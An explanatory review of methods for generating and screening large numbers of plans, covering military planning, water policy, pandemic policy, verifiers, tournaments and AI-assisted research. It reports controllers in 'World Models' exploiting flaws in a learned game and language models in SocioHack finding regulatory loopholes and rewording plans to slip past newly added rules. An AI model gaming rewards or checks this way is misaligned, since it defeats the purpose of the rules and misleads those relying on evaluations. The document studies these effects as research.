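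The scoring formula contains a judgement about lives that a commander might want to see. It adds 1.1 times the enemy's remaining strength and subtracts 0.2 times the defenders', and lower scores are better. Destroying one more unit of the enemy's strength therefore offsets the loss of 5.5 units of the defenders' strength.

FOX-GA enforces variety during the search, while Schubert and colleagues group similar plans afterward. They argue that an officer who sees a single recommendation can only accept or reject it, and may start to ignore the system. With seven platoons, their program sorted the plans into 51 groups, only two of which contained any plan that stopped the enemy. An officer who looks through these groups learns how little room for error there is, which they could not learn from the best plan's score alone.

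To test how much a stronger enemy matters, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, fixed one plan for the blue side in each of 50 invented scenarios and varied the red side's reply. Blue won 92 per cent of simulated battles when red made one random reply, and 82 per cent when red drew eight replies and used the best. Their measure of blue's advantage fell from 0.516 with one reply to 0.485 with eight and 0.479 with sixteen, so most of the drop had occurred by eight replies.

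Red, however, chose the reply with the highest quality score, which does not depend on blue's plan, so it did not really adapt to blue. A reply designed to defeat blue's particular plan could do more damage. Vidra and colleagues also gave blue five specialised planning programs, whose best proposals it revised after criticism. Blue's advantage rose to 0.509, but its win rate stayed at 82 per cent. These results concern simple random planners and a home-made score that no military expert has validated.

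The researchers' most useful finding may be a bug they caught in their program. It stored a setting meant to change how each scenario was framed but never used it, so plans looked perfectly robust to changes in framing. A planner who tests a flood programme under fifty futures should first confirm that the differences between them affect the score.

Outsiders know little about how such systems perform in service. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations* that security restrictions limit public evaluations of complete systems. US Air Force trials with planners are a partial exception. None of the studies above compares a simulated result with the outcome of a real operation.

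### Water supply and pandemic policy

Public planners usually have several aims they cannot reduce to one number. *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change*, a 2013 paper by Joseph Kasprzyk, Patrick Reed and colleagues, addresses this problem using the example of a city in the lower Rio Grande valley in Texas. The city can get water through permanent rights, short-term leases and options to buy more later. A cheap mix of these may leave it short in a drought, while a safe one may leave it paying for water it never uses.

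An evolutionary search discards every *dominated* plan, meaning one for which some other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The planners then simulate the remaining plans in many possible futures, which differ in conditions such as demand and water availability whose probabilities nobody can estimate reliably. Statistical methods identify the conditions under which a plan fails, and people use interactive graphics to compare the plans and choose one. In the Texas case, testing for robustness changed which plans looked attractive.

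This method lets people weigh the aims themselves, but it also gives them more plans to read. If two plans have unrelated scores on each of m objectives, the chance that one dominates the other is 2^(1 − m), which is 50 per cent for two objectives and 3 per cent for six. With six objectives, the search can therefore discard very few plans. The graphics let people filter thousands of plans by cost or reliability before reading any, but only by qualities that the simulation measures.

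The original method can also miss plans that do moderately well in every scenario, because it searches under one set of assumptions about the future and tests for robustness afterwards. In *Incorporating deeply uncertain factors into the many objective search process* (2017), Watson and Kasprzyk moved some of the uncertain conditions into the search itself, which requires more simulation for every candidate.

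Whitacre and colleagues add that a plan should be cheap to change when something happens that no scenario covered. If two flood programmes do equally well in every simulated future, a score based only on those futures will rank them the same, even if one leaves land free for another basin and the other builds on it. Partly for this reason, Whitacre and colleagues warn against assuming that solving the optimisation model solves the planning problem.

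Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Risto Miikkulainen and colleagues evolved policies using a learned predictor instead of a hand-built simulator, as described in *From Prediction to Prescription* (2021). They trained a neural network on case numbers and government restrictions in many countries to predict new cases from recent cases and restrictions. A second network took in the state of the epidemic and proposed restrictions for the coming days. Evolution adjusted this second network to keep cases low and restrictions mild, using the predictor to estimate how many cases its policies would lead to. The search produced a range of policies with different balances between the two goals.

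Restrictions on schools and workplaces came out as the most important, and some evolved policies alternated between tightening and loosening them. Miikkulainen and colleagues also found that the results of lifting restrictions could be unreliable. A predictor like this is less reliable when a policy differs from what governments had tried. It also learns from countries that tightened rules because cases were rising, which could make strict rules look harmful. To counter this, the researchers built the predictor so that a stricter rule could never raise its forecast of cases. This removes one way to exploit the predictor, but it still has to learn the size of each effect from the data.

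Predictions of this kind are much easier to check later than policies. In the Pandemic Response Challenge, which XPRIZE and the company Cognizant ran in 2020 and 2021, the organisers could compare the teams' forecasts with the case numbers that followed. But they had to score the teams' proposed policies with a predictor and a panel of judges, because nobody could observe what would have happened if a country had adopted them.

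### A controller that exploited its learned model

Games make the missing comparison possible, because a strategy evolved in a learned model can be tested afterwards in the real game. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber made this comparison in *World Models* (2018), using a task based on the computer game Doom. The player dodges fireballs from monsters across a room and scores one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a neural network on them to predict what happens next. The network could then be played as a game itself.

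"World Models" evolved a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside a learned model of a video game. Each generation had 64 controllers, each scored by its average over 16 games. The first controllers used movements that stopped the monsters in the model from ever shooting, and could make a fireball disappear as it formed. These movements didn't work in the real game, where the monsters kept firing.

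Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the learned game less predictable. Their network gives probabilities for what comes next, and a temperature setting controls how much chance enters when the program draws from them. These are the average scores of controllers evolved at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
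| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives for about 210 steps in the real game, so at the lowest temperature the controller did no better than chance there, despite a nearly perfect score in the learned game. With more randomness, it could no longer rely on the trick and had to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.30, the learned game was so erratic that the controller learned less from it.

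Anyone who saw only the middle column would have chosen the worst controller. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing the controllers in the real game. A flood authority cannot test its programmes that way, so it would know that adding some randomness probably helps, but not how much to add.

"World Models" also points out that its controller could read the internal state of the learned game, which an ordinary player can't see, and that this made flaws easier to find. The same trade-off arises for strategic plans, because detailed output from a simulator gives a search more to learn from but also more ways to exploit the simulator's flaws.

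### SocioHack: plans that exploit rules

A plan that exploits a simulator's flaw fails when someone carries it out, but one that exploits a gap in real laws or regulations may succeed while defeating their purpose. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied this with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed, using the version of each from before the fix. The other 40 are invented, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds.

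A language model writes a plan in prose to score highly under the rules, without being told to look for loopholes. A second language model matches the plan to a fixed list of possible actions, works out their consequences from written rules and calculates the score. Whenever a plan exploits a gap in the rules, the program adds a rule to close it and the search continues. Liu and colleagues then count how many of the known repairs match something the search found.

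They compared reinforcement learning with three methods that generate the same number of plans but leave the model unchanged: EvoPrompt, which runs an evolutionary search over a population of plans, independent sampling, and repeated prompting with the growing list of rules. On the real regulations, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61 per cent of the gaps, EvoPrompt and independent sampling 53 to 54 per cent, and repeated prompting 43 per cent. EvoPrompt therefore had no advantage over independent sampling on the real regulations, as was true of evolution in many of the comparisons by Oved and colleagues. On the realistic invented systems, it did better than independent sampling, with 52 per cent against 44.

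A language model also rated how feasible the plans were, from 1 to 4:

| Rule systems | Population search | Repeated prompting | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real regulations | 1.91 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| Invented, realistic | 2.13 | 2.04 | 2.22 |
| Invented, fictional | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.86 |

Population search produced the least feasible plans in two of the three groups, and the gap was by far the largest on the real regulations. Its plans also received the highest ratings for severity, meaning the harm they could do. Liu and colleagues think the severity came from made-up details about institutions. Their simulator may have failed to filter out such details, since it converts every plan into actions from a fixed list and could credit a plan for an action that the plan's own description makes impossible. A model also produced the feasibility ratings, so they are better evidence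 of a difference between methods than of how many plans would work.

Liu and colleagues checked parts of their simulator. People accepted 89.8 per cent of the actions it extracted from a sample of plans. The model that wrote the plans could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, which suggests that it was not simply learning what the simulator scores highly. The researchers present the results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of damage in real economies.

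The repairs had limited success. In five of the systems, Liu and colleagues extended the run from 10 rounds to 100, closing gaps as they went. Scores peaked early, but the search kept finding new loopholes. Later plans often kept the mechanism of an earlier one while matching the wording of the new rules more closely, which would have made them harder for a reader to object to. Many of the added rules banned the visible form of a plan without removing its cause. Legislators could run the same process on a draft law before it takes effect, provided that experts verify what it finds.

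### Several models

A search that scores plans in several models can't easily exploit a flaw that only one of them has. Thanard Kurutach and colleagues used this approach to train controllers for simulated robots in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018). A controller trained on a single learned model tended to exploit situations for which the model had little data, and using several models reduced this. The researchers stopped each round of training once fewer than 70 per cent of the models showed an improvement, then collected new data from the actual task.

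The benefit depends on how far the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of k models has errors with standard deviation σ_e, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is then

σ_e² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

In the earlier case of 800 plans, with errors three times as large as the differences in true value, the winner was worth 1.0 on average. Ten models with unrelated errors would raise this to 2.3. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, ten models would raise it only to 1.3, and even an unlimited number would raise it to no more than 1.4.

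Ten flood models fitted to the same river records probably share many of their errors, so two models built by separate teams on different principles could be more useful than ten variants of one. Averaging a plan's scores across models also lets a huge error in one model outweigh the rest, so a planner worried about such errors could use the median or lowest score instead.

### Varied scenarios

Testing in many futures guards against plans that work only if everything goes as expected. Testing works best when the search uses only some of these futures. If the authority evolves flood programmes on 20 simulated decades, the winner will suit those 20 unusually well. Scoring the finalists on 200 fresh decades removes that advantage, as long as the authority doesn't repeatedly use the fresh set to pick winners. But the fresh decades come from the same simulator, so they share its mistaken assumptions.

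Planners also have to decide how to combine a plan's results across futures. In an average, good outcomes can offset a disaster. The worst case depends entirely on one extreme future, even if someone added that future without much thought. Counting the futures in which a plan meets a minimum standard is a compromise, but it ignores how badly the plan fails in the others.

### Penalties for uncertainty

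A search can also lower a plan's score where the model's predictions are uncertain. *MOPO*, a 2020 paper by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated uncertainty from the reward at every step. It proves that the reduced score cannot exceed the true one on average if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's errors. In practice, the uncertainty estimate comes from a group of learned models, which doesn't guarantee that the penalty is large enough.

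Suppose five flood models give one programme an average score of 5 with a spread of 2, and another an average of 4 with a spread of 0.5. If the authority subtracts the spread from the average, the totals are 3 and 3.5, and the second programme ranks higher. This method penalises unusual plans most, because the models' scores differ most for plans nobody has tried, yet finding unusual plans is a main reason to run a large search. It also doesn't penalise an error that all the models share, because such an error doesn't increase the spread.

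The evidence for heavier penalties on bad outcomes is weak, and such penalties apply only to harms that the scoring already recognises. Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative terms in their scoring by factors from 0 to 20. Larger factors delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many known loopholes the search eventually found.

### Adaptive opponents

When the main uncertainty is what other people will do, an opponent that adapts to the plan tests it harder than a scripted one. Kewley and Embrechts found that using an adaptive opponent improved results. This approach also suits the flood programme, because upstream districts may respond to a barrier by building higher banks. The authority could evolve those responses alongside its programme and look for a programme that still works against the most difficult ones.

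In TEMPO, the opponents came from a population with the same weaknesses as the players. Playing against them, the players never learned to buy intelligence or to cope with someone who waits and then concentrates everything on one weapon. Johnson and colleagues considered adding opponents with strategies that people had found effective, which would at least have exposed the players to known methods. A flood authority could similarly ask engineers from the upstream districts to play their own side in the simulator, and add the strategies they try to the tests.

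## Tests of ways to screen large numbers of candidates

Harder tests take more resources per plan, so planners can usually run them on only a small share of the candidates. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how poorly simple methods choose among many candidates. They had a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answer each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 answers per problem to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. They then tried three ways of choosing one answer per problem: taking the most common, taking the one a reward model scored highest, and holding a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement any of these methods made in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

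Voting picks the most common answer, so it misses a right answer that appears only five times in 10,000 samples. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), voting finds the right answer only if it is also the model's most common answer, however many samples there are. Planners also can't use a simple vote to choose among 40-page plans, since no two are identical.

The reward model's failure matters more for plans because the model scored each answer separately. Brown and colleagues read 105 explanations that had led to right answers on an easier set of problems, and over 90 per cent of them followed valid steps. A better evaluator could therefore have recognised more of the right answers by checking their reasoning.

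Extra samples can't replace such an evaluator. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that picks at random from M actions, one of which is bad. Every action turns up equally often, so the bad one can't be identified by counting samples.

These experiments used models that are now old, and later evaluators have closed most of the gap on some sets of questions. But small error rates still do a lot of harm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test in which a checker chose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. A perfect checker found a right answer for 77.2 per cent of the problems, which was every problem with at least one right answer among the 32. When the experimenters reversed 10 per cent of its verdicts at random, the figure fell to 53.1 per cent, and with 30 per cent reversed it fell to 28.7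 per cent. A checker that looked only at the format of the answer reached 21.3 per cent, about the same as choosing at random.

### Staged tests

A staged screen runs quick tests first and uses slower ones only on the candidates that pass. For the flood programmes, an exact checker could remove plans that exceed the budget, and a learned predictor could then remove those likely to flood the town. The simulator could test the rest before an engineer reads any.

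A slower test should sometimes run before a quicker one. If tests reject plans independently of one another, the average screening time is lowest when they run in increasing order of the time each takes divided by the share of plans it rejects. Suppose one test takes a minute and rejects 10 per cent of plans, and another takes four minutes and rejects 80 per cent. Screening takes an average of 4.6 minutes per plan if the one-minute test runs first, and 4.2 if the four-minute test does.

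Co-Scientist, Google's system for research proposals, screens candidates in stages. A language model first looks for obvious flaws without searching the literature, and proposals that pass get a full review with a web search. Gottweis and colleagues compared the two reviews on 200 published ideas, which they treated as correct but not new. The quick review rated novelty too high (6.14 out of 10, against 2.38 in the full review) and correctness too low (7.4, against 8.46). Because rejected plans get no further review, a later stage can correct an early stage's mistake only when the early stage passed a bad plan.

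If each of three tests independently passes 90 per cent of good plans, only 73 per cent survive all three. Plans that succeed in a way the test's designer didn't foresee are the most likely to be rejected. Brown and colleagues found this in CodeContests, a collection of programming problems, where the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one program listed as correct. In some cases, this was because the problem allowed several outputs and the test accepted only one.

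A test's overall accuracy doesn't show how many good plans it rejects. If 10 of 800 plans are good, a test that rejects all 800 is 98.75 per cent accurate. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) therefore measures separately how accurate a checker is, how often it acts and how much harm it does. These measures distinguish an accurate checker that rarely acts from a cautious one that misses many correct candidates.

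Planners can estimate the losses by sending a random sample of rejected plans to the next stage. Suppose a predictor rejects 720 of the 800 programmes, and the authority runs 40 of the rejects through the simulator. Even if all 40 fail, the rejects could include about 50 that would pass, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Planners can do this without knowing the plans' true values, but it measures only how often the predictor disagrees with the simulator.

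The bad plans the authority uses to choose a test also matter. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) compared two ways of choosing a checker that picks one of five answers about a video. The checker that did best at rejecting denials of events picked the right answer for about 48 per cent of 400 videos. The one that did best on wrong answers whose content matched the right ones was correct for about 53 per cent. Similarly, a test that catches crude errors planted by engineers may miss subtler ones in plans that have survived many generations of selection.

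### Successive halving

When the slow test is a simulator with random weather, planners can give every plan a few runs and save the rest for the plans that look best. Successive halving does this in rounds. Each round splits the same total number of runs equally among the remaining plans, then drops the worse half.

Suppose the river authority has 800 programmes and can do 7,200 runs. In the first round, each programme gets one run. The best 400 then get two more each, the best 200 of those get four more, and so on. Each round takes about 800 runs. After the ninth round, three programmes remain, each with more than 500 runs, compared with nine each if the runs had been divided equally.

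The main risk is that the best programme gets an unlucky score in the first round. If true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the error in a single run has a standard deviation of 3, the best of 800 programmes has about a 14 per cent chance of scoring in the bottom half on its only run. Four runs each would cut that to under 2 per cent, but would use 3,200 of the 7,200 runs in that round.

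In a two-round version, the authority gives every programme four runs, then gives the top 40 another hundred each. Under the same assumptions, the winner is worth about 2.9 on average, compared with 2.25 if every programme gets nine runs. Both methods use the same total number of runs, so the whole gain comes from how the authority divides them. A perfect evaluator would find a programme worth 3.18.

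The method is likely to discard plans whose benefits appear only in rare futures. Suppose one programme costs more than the others but saves the town in a storm that hits one decade in fifty. If the authority tests every programme on the same four simulated decades, there is a 92 per cent chance that the storm will be missing from all four and the programme will look like a waste of money. The authority could put a severe storm into the first round and give it the proper weight in the score.

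By repeating some runs, planners can see how large the random error is and so estimate how often halving discards a plan that would eventually have ranked first in the simulator.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a learned predictor that takes few resources to run and is used in place of a full evaluator that takes many. Planners first run the full evaluator on a varied sample of plans and train the surrogate on the results. The surrogate then scores every plan. Planners run the full evaluator on the plans the surrogate ranks highest, along with a few chosen at random, and retrain the surrogate on all the results before the next generation.

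Running the evaluator on the top-ranked plans shows which ones the surrogate overrates. The random plans are needed because the top-ranked group leaves out any good plans that the surrogate ranked low.

A surrogate screens out fewer good plans when its scores correlate more strongly with the evaluator's. Suppose it passes the top tenth of 800 plans to the simulator, and both sets of scores are roughly normal. The plan that the simulator would rank first has a 98 per cent chance of getting through if the correlation is 0.8, and a 64 per cent chance if it is 0.5. Planners can measure this correlation by scoring randomly chosen plans with both, without knowing the plans' true values. The surrogate is most likely to wrongly reject plans unlike any in its training sample.

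In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 400 million parameters as a surrogate for Weaver, an evaluator that combines 33 language models. The surrogate learned to predict Weaver's verdicts on answers to test questions. It kept about 98 per cent of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for checking by 99.97 per cent. Because it learned from Weaver's verdicts rather than from the right answers, it probably learned many of Weaver's mistakes too. The training and test answers also came from the same data, so the result doesn't show how accurate a surrogate would be in an evolutionary search, where the population moves away from the plans the surrogate learned from.

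A fixed evaluator can become less reliable as the candidates improve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 language models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks that Stroebl and colleagues also used. HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 per cent of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed, those from weak models were wrong more often. These findings can both be true because weak models write many more wrong programs.

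For evaluators that give a score, setting a separate pass threshold for each model that generates candidates can partly remedy the problem. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong mathematics answers from the larger of two Llama models passed a fixed threshold more often than those from the smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set each Llama model's threshold so that 90 per cent of its right answers passed. Setting such thresholds requires examples known to be right, which strategic planners rarely have.

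### Tournaments

In a tournament, a judge compares two plans at a time, and a program turns the results into ratings. Under the Elo system, the expected chance that plan i beats plan j is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

where R_i and R_j are their current ratings. After each match, plan i's rating changes by K × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. If a plan rated 1,400 meets one rated 1,200, its expected chance of winning is 76 per cent. With K at 32, it gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing.

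*SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing models' answers to scientific questions, warns that Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. One remedy is a rating system, such as TrueSkill, that also records how uncertain each rating is. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a tournament of economics papers that uses TrueSkill. A language model judges each pair twice, with the papers in reverse order the second time, and the match is a tie if the verdicts differ.

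A simple knockout among 800 plans needs only 799 matches, but the best plan must win all ten rounds. If the judge picks the better plan 80 per cent of the time, the best plan has an 11 per cent chance of doing so. More matches per plan would improve its chances.

Co-Scientist gives each new proposal a rating of 1,200 and concentrates its comparisons on new proposals, highly rated ones and pairs of similar proposals. It compares highly rated proposals through simulated debates of several turns and the rest in a single turn. This saves computing but increases the risk that a good proposal with a poor early result gets few chances to raise its rating. A sound proposal that is hard to argue for is also likely to lose.

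Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right on 78.4 per cent of questions. On 203 open research goals, ratings rose as the system used more computing. This result is weaker evidence, because the system's own judge produced the ratings and nobody knew the right answers.

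Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three language models on 11 goals, without knowing which system had produced each output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). But random ranking would give an average of 2.5, and Gottweis and colleagues say they need larger studies to draw reliable conclusions.

### Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's proposals

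Laboratory tests are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of a proposal. In one study, Co-Scientist searched for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists read 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five to test on cells. Three inhibited leukaemia cells, and all three already had some supporting evidence. Gottweis and colleagues then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against this disease, and experts chose three from the top of the list. One, KIRA6, inhibited the cells. It was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against the non-leukaemia control cells, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control.

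| What Co-Scientist proposed | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, first group | 5 | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia drug combinations | 7 | 5 worked better together in one cell line, 3 in another |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | 3 | Drugs for 2 reduced fibrosis in laboratory-grown tissue |

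In another test, microbiologists gave the system a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding about how some mobile genetic elements spread between bacteria.

These results are respectable, but they don't show how much the tournament contributed. Experts made the final choice of drugs and targets, and Gottweis and colleagues report no tests of low-ranked proposals. If three of five low-ranked drugs had also worked, the ranking would have added nothing. An authority that uses a tournament could make this comparison by also simulating a few randomly chosen low-ranked plans.

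The process saved the experts time. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the request, and experts spent about three hours reviewing the results.

Planners can measure a judge's consistency without knowing which plans are good. They can repeat comparisons, swap the order in which the judge sees the two plans, and look for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If verdicts often change or form cycles, the ratings are unreliable. But consistent ratings aren't necessarily right, since a judge who always prefers the longer plan is perfectly consistent.

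### Grouping similar plans

Schubert and colleagues grouped similar platoon placements for officers to look through. Showing only one plan from each group would also reduce how much there is to read. Co-Scientist measures how similar its proposals are to remove duplicates and help scientists explore the set.

If the 800 flood programmes fall into 40 groups of 20, an engineer can read one from each group in 80 hours, then the other 19 in the most promising group in another 38. Reading all 800 would take 1,600 hours. Suppose half the variation in true value lies between groups and half within them, and that the engineer judges every programme correctly. The best programme found this way would be worth about 2.5 on average, in the same units as before. Reading 59 programmes chosen at random would take just as long, and the best of them would be worth about 2.3 on average.

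The gain is that small because a good plan may sit in a group whose representative is poor. Grouping plans by similar wording makes this more likely, since changing one sentence can alter what a plan does. Grouping them by their simulated effects, such as which streets flood in which storms, is safer but requires simulating every plan first. Reading one plan from each group loses little if the plans within each group are near copies that also behave alike.

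An authority can check the groups by having engineers read a second plan from some of them, chosen at random. If the verdicts on the two plans often differ, the groups are too broad. Like the other spot checks, this tests agreement with the engineers' judgement, not the plans' true value.

### Combining weak evaluators

Weaver is a method for building one good evaluator from many poor ones. It first converts every score to a pass or fail and drops uninformative evaluators, such as those that pass nearly everything. It then estimates how accurate each remaining evaluator is and gives more weight to the better ones.

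Weaver estimates accuracy mainly from how often evaluators agree. A simplified case shows how this can work without the right answers. Suppose half of all plans are good and that three evaluators, A, B and C, make independent mistakes, equally often on good and bad plans. If their accuracies are 90, 80 and 70 per cent, A and B agree on 74 per cent of plans, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent. Let c be twice the rate of agreement minus 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. A's accuracy x then satisfies

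(2x − 1)² = c_AB × c_AC / c_BC = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so x is 0.9, which is correct. Nobody had to label a single plan as good or bad.

The method goes wrong when evaluators share mistakes. Suppose C is a copy of B, so both are 80 per cent accurate and always agree. The same calculation now puts A's accuracy at 74 per cent and that of B and C at 100 per cent, so B and C would outvote A even though A is the most accurate. With four or more evaluators, planners can repeat the calculation with different sets of three. If the estimates disagree, at least one assumption is wrong. But if all the evaluators share a blind spot, they will agree about the plans it affects, and the calculation will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

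Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, with 100 answers to each from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

| Method of choosing | Average of the four sets | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect evaluator (coverage) | 91.9% | 81.0% |

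This closes most of the gap that Brown and colleagues had found with simpler methods, though on different questions and with a stronger model. It also shows that an unweighted average can do worse than a vote. Weaver still needed some questions with known answers. In one comparison, its average was 79.0 per cent with a fixed pass mark, 84.5 per cent when 1 per cent of the questions had known answers, and 87.5 per cent when 5 per cent did.

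Going from one evaluator to as many as fifteen raised accuracy by up to 8.5 points, but the gains slowed as more were added. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to biases that the evaluators share on hard questions. Weaver also performed poorly on a competition mathematics set where few of the candidate answers were right. Strategic planners are likely to have few good candidates too. A combination of evaluators is most likely to discard a good plan when it looks wrong to most of them for the same reason.

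Iyengar's reanalysis of public data from the project gives a less favourable result on one subject. Selecting answers by Weaver's combined score gave a correct answer to 86 to 93 per cent of the mathematics questions, compared with about 81 per cent for panels of language-model judges. On 646 GPQA questions, the score was right only about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for a single call to a randomly chosen judge. The answers came from an older Llama model and the question set differed from the one in the table, so these results don't directly contradict the table's. They show that an evaluator's success on one kind of question is weak evidence of success on another.

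Iyengar also measured how many mistakes the judges shared. Of 11,015 wrong mathematics answers, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent. The increase was proportionally larger for wrong answers, so the extra calls did not help. On GPQA, the same change reduced the share of wrong answers accepted and increased the share of right ones. With 64 candidates per question, it raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

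### Dividing a budget between candidates and checks

Every check uses computing that could have produced another candidate. Iyengar derives a formula for the best division. If a program picks at random among the candidates that pass, the chance that its choice is good is

S_N = P(good | pass) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

where N is the number of candidates and q is the share that pass. As N grows, S_N approaches P(good | pass), the ceiling that false positives impose.

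Suppose 1 per cent of plans are good, and a checker passes 90 per cent of good plans and 5 per cent of bad ones. Producing a plan takes one unit of effort, as does each check, and 200 units are available. Producing 100 plans and checking each once gives a 15 per cent chance of ending up with a good one. Producing 66 and requiring each to pass two independent checks raises the chance to 39 per cent. But if the second check always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 15 per cent.

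Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates these quantities from a pilot set of tasks with known answers. It typically takes 32 candidates per task and records which are right and which the checker passes. It also estimates how often different models fail on the same tasks and how often repeated checks make the same mistake. It then predicts the success rate for each way of spending the budget and chooses the one with the highest predicted rate.

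On tasks outside the pilot, this method came within 0.8 points of the best division chosen in hindsight for mathematics, science questions and programming. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one set of problems. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on one mathematics set, because a single answer from it exceeded the small budgets. Producing candidates with only one check each was nearly ideal for another mathematics set but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.

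How strict a filter should be also depends on the number of candidates. An AI agent repaired 32.5 per cent of a set of real software faults with one attempt each. Rejecting attempts that a language model rated below 0.5 cut this to 25.1 per cent, because the filter removed good repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more.

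Ignoring shared mistakes made the choice of budget worse and also leads planners to expect too much from extra candidates. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 per cent of them at least once. Ten attempts actually solved 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

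SPLIT is harder to apply to strategic plans because it learns from many similar tasks with known answers, while the river authority has only one valley to plan for and no known answer. The authority could build a pilot from smaller planning problems and treat a detailed simulator's results as correct, which would help it divide its computing between fast and slow models of the river. The pilot could not show how often the detailed simulator is wrong, or whether the authority's own problem is one that more candidates would never solve.

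## How well people and language models judge plans

After screening, a human or model judge still has to choose from a short list of plans. Researchers can test a judge by carrying out the plans to see whether the highly rated ones do better, or by comparing the judge's ratings with another judge's. Carrying out plans takes far more work, and only one of the studies below did it.

### Research ideas before and after execution

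*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts can tell in advance which research ideas will work. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and others generated by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and assigned each a random idea from their preferred topics. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea.

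The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Afterwards, 58 expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project. These are the average scores out of 10:

| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
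|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores also fell significantly more on each measure. The human ideas' lead after execution is less certain, because it isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. Poor execution of the AI ideas is unlikely to explain their larger drop, since reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and for keeping to the original idea.

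The early scores were poor predictors of how individual ideas turned out, which is the more worrying result for anyone choosing among plans. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17. The correlation for excitement was −0.32, so the ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to do worse. Among the human ideas, the correlation was 0.02 for effectiveness and 0.16 for the overall score.

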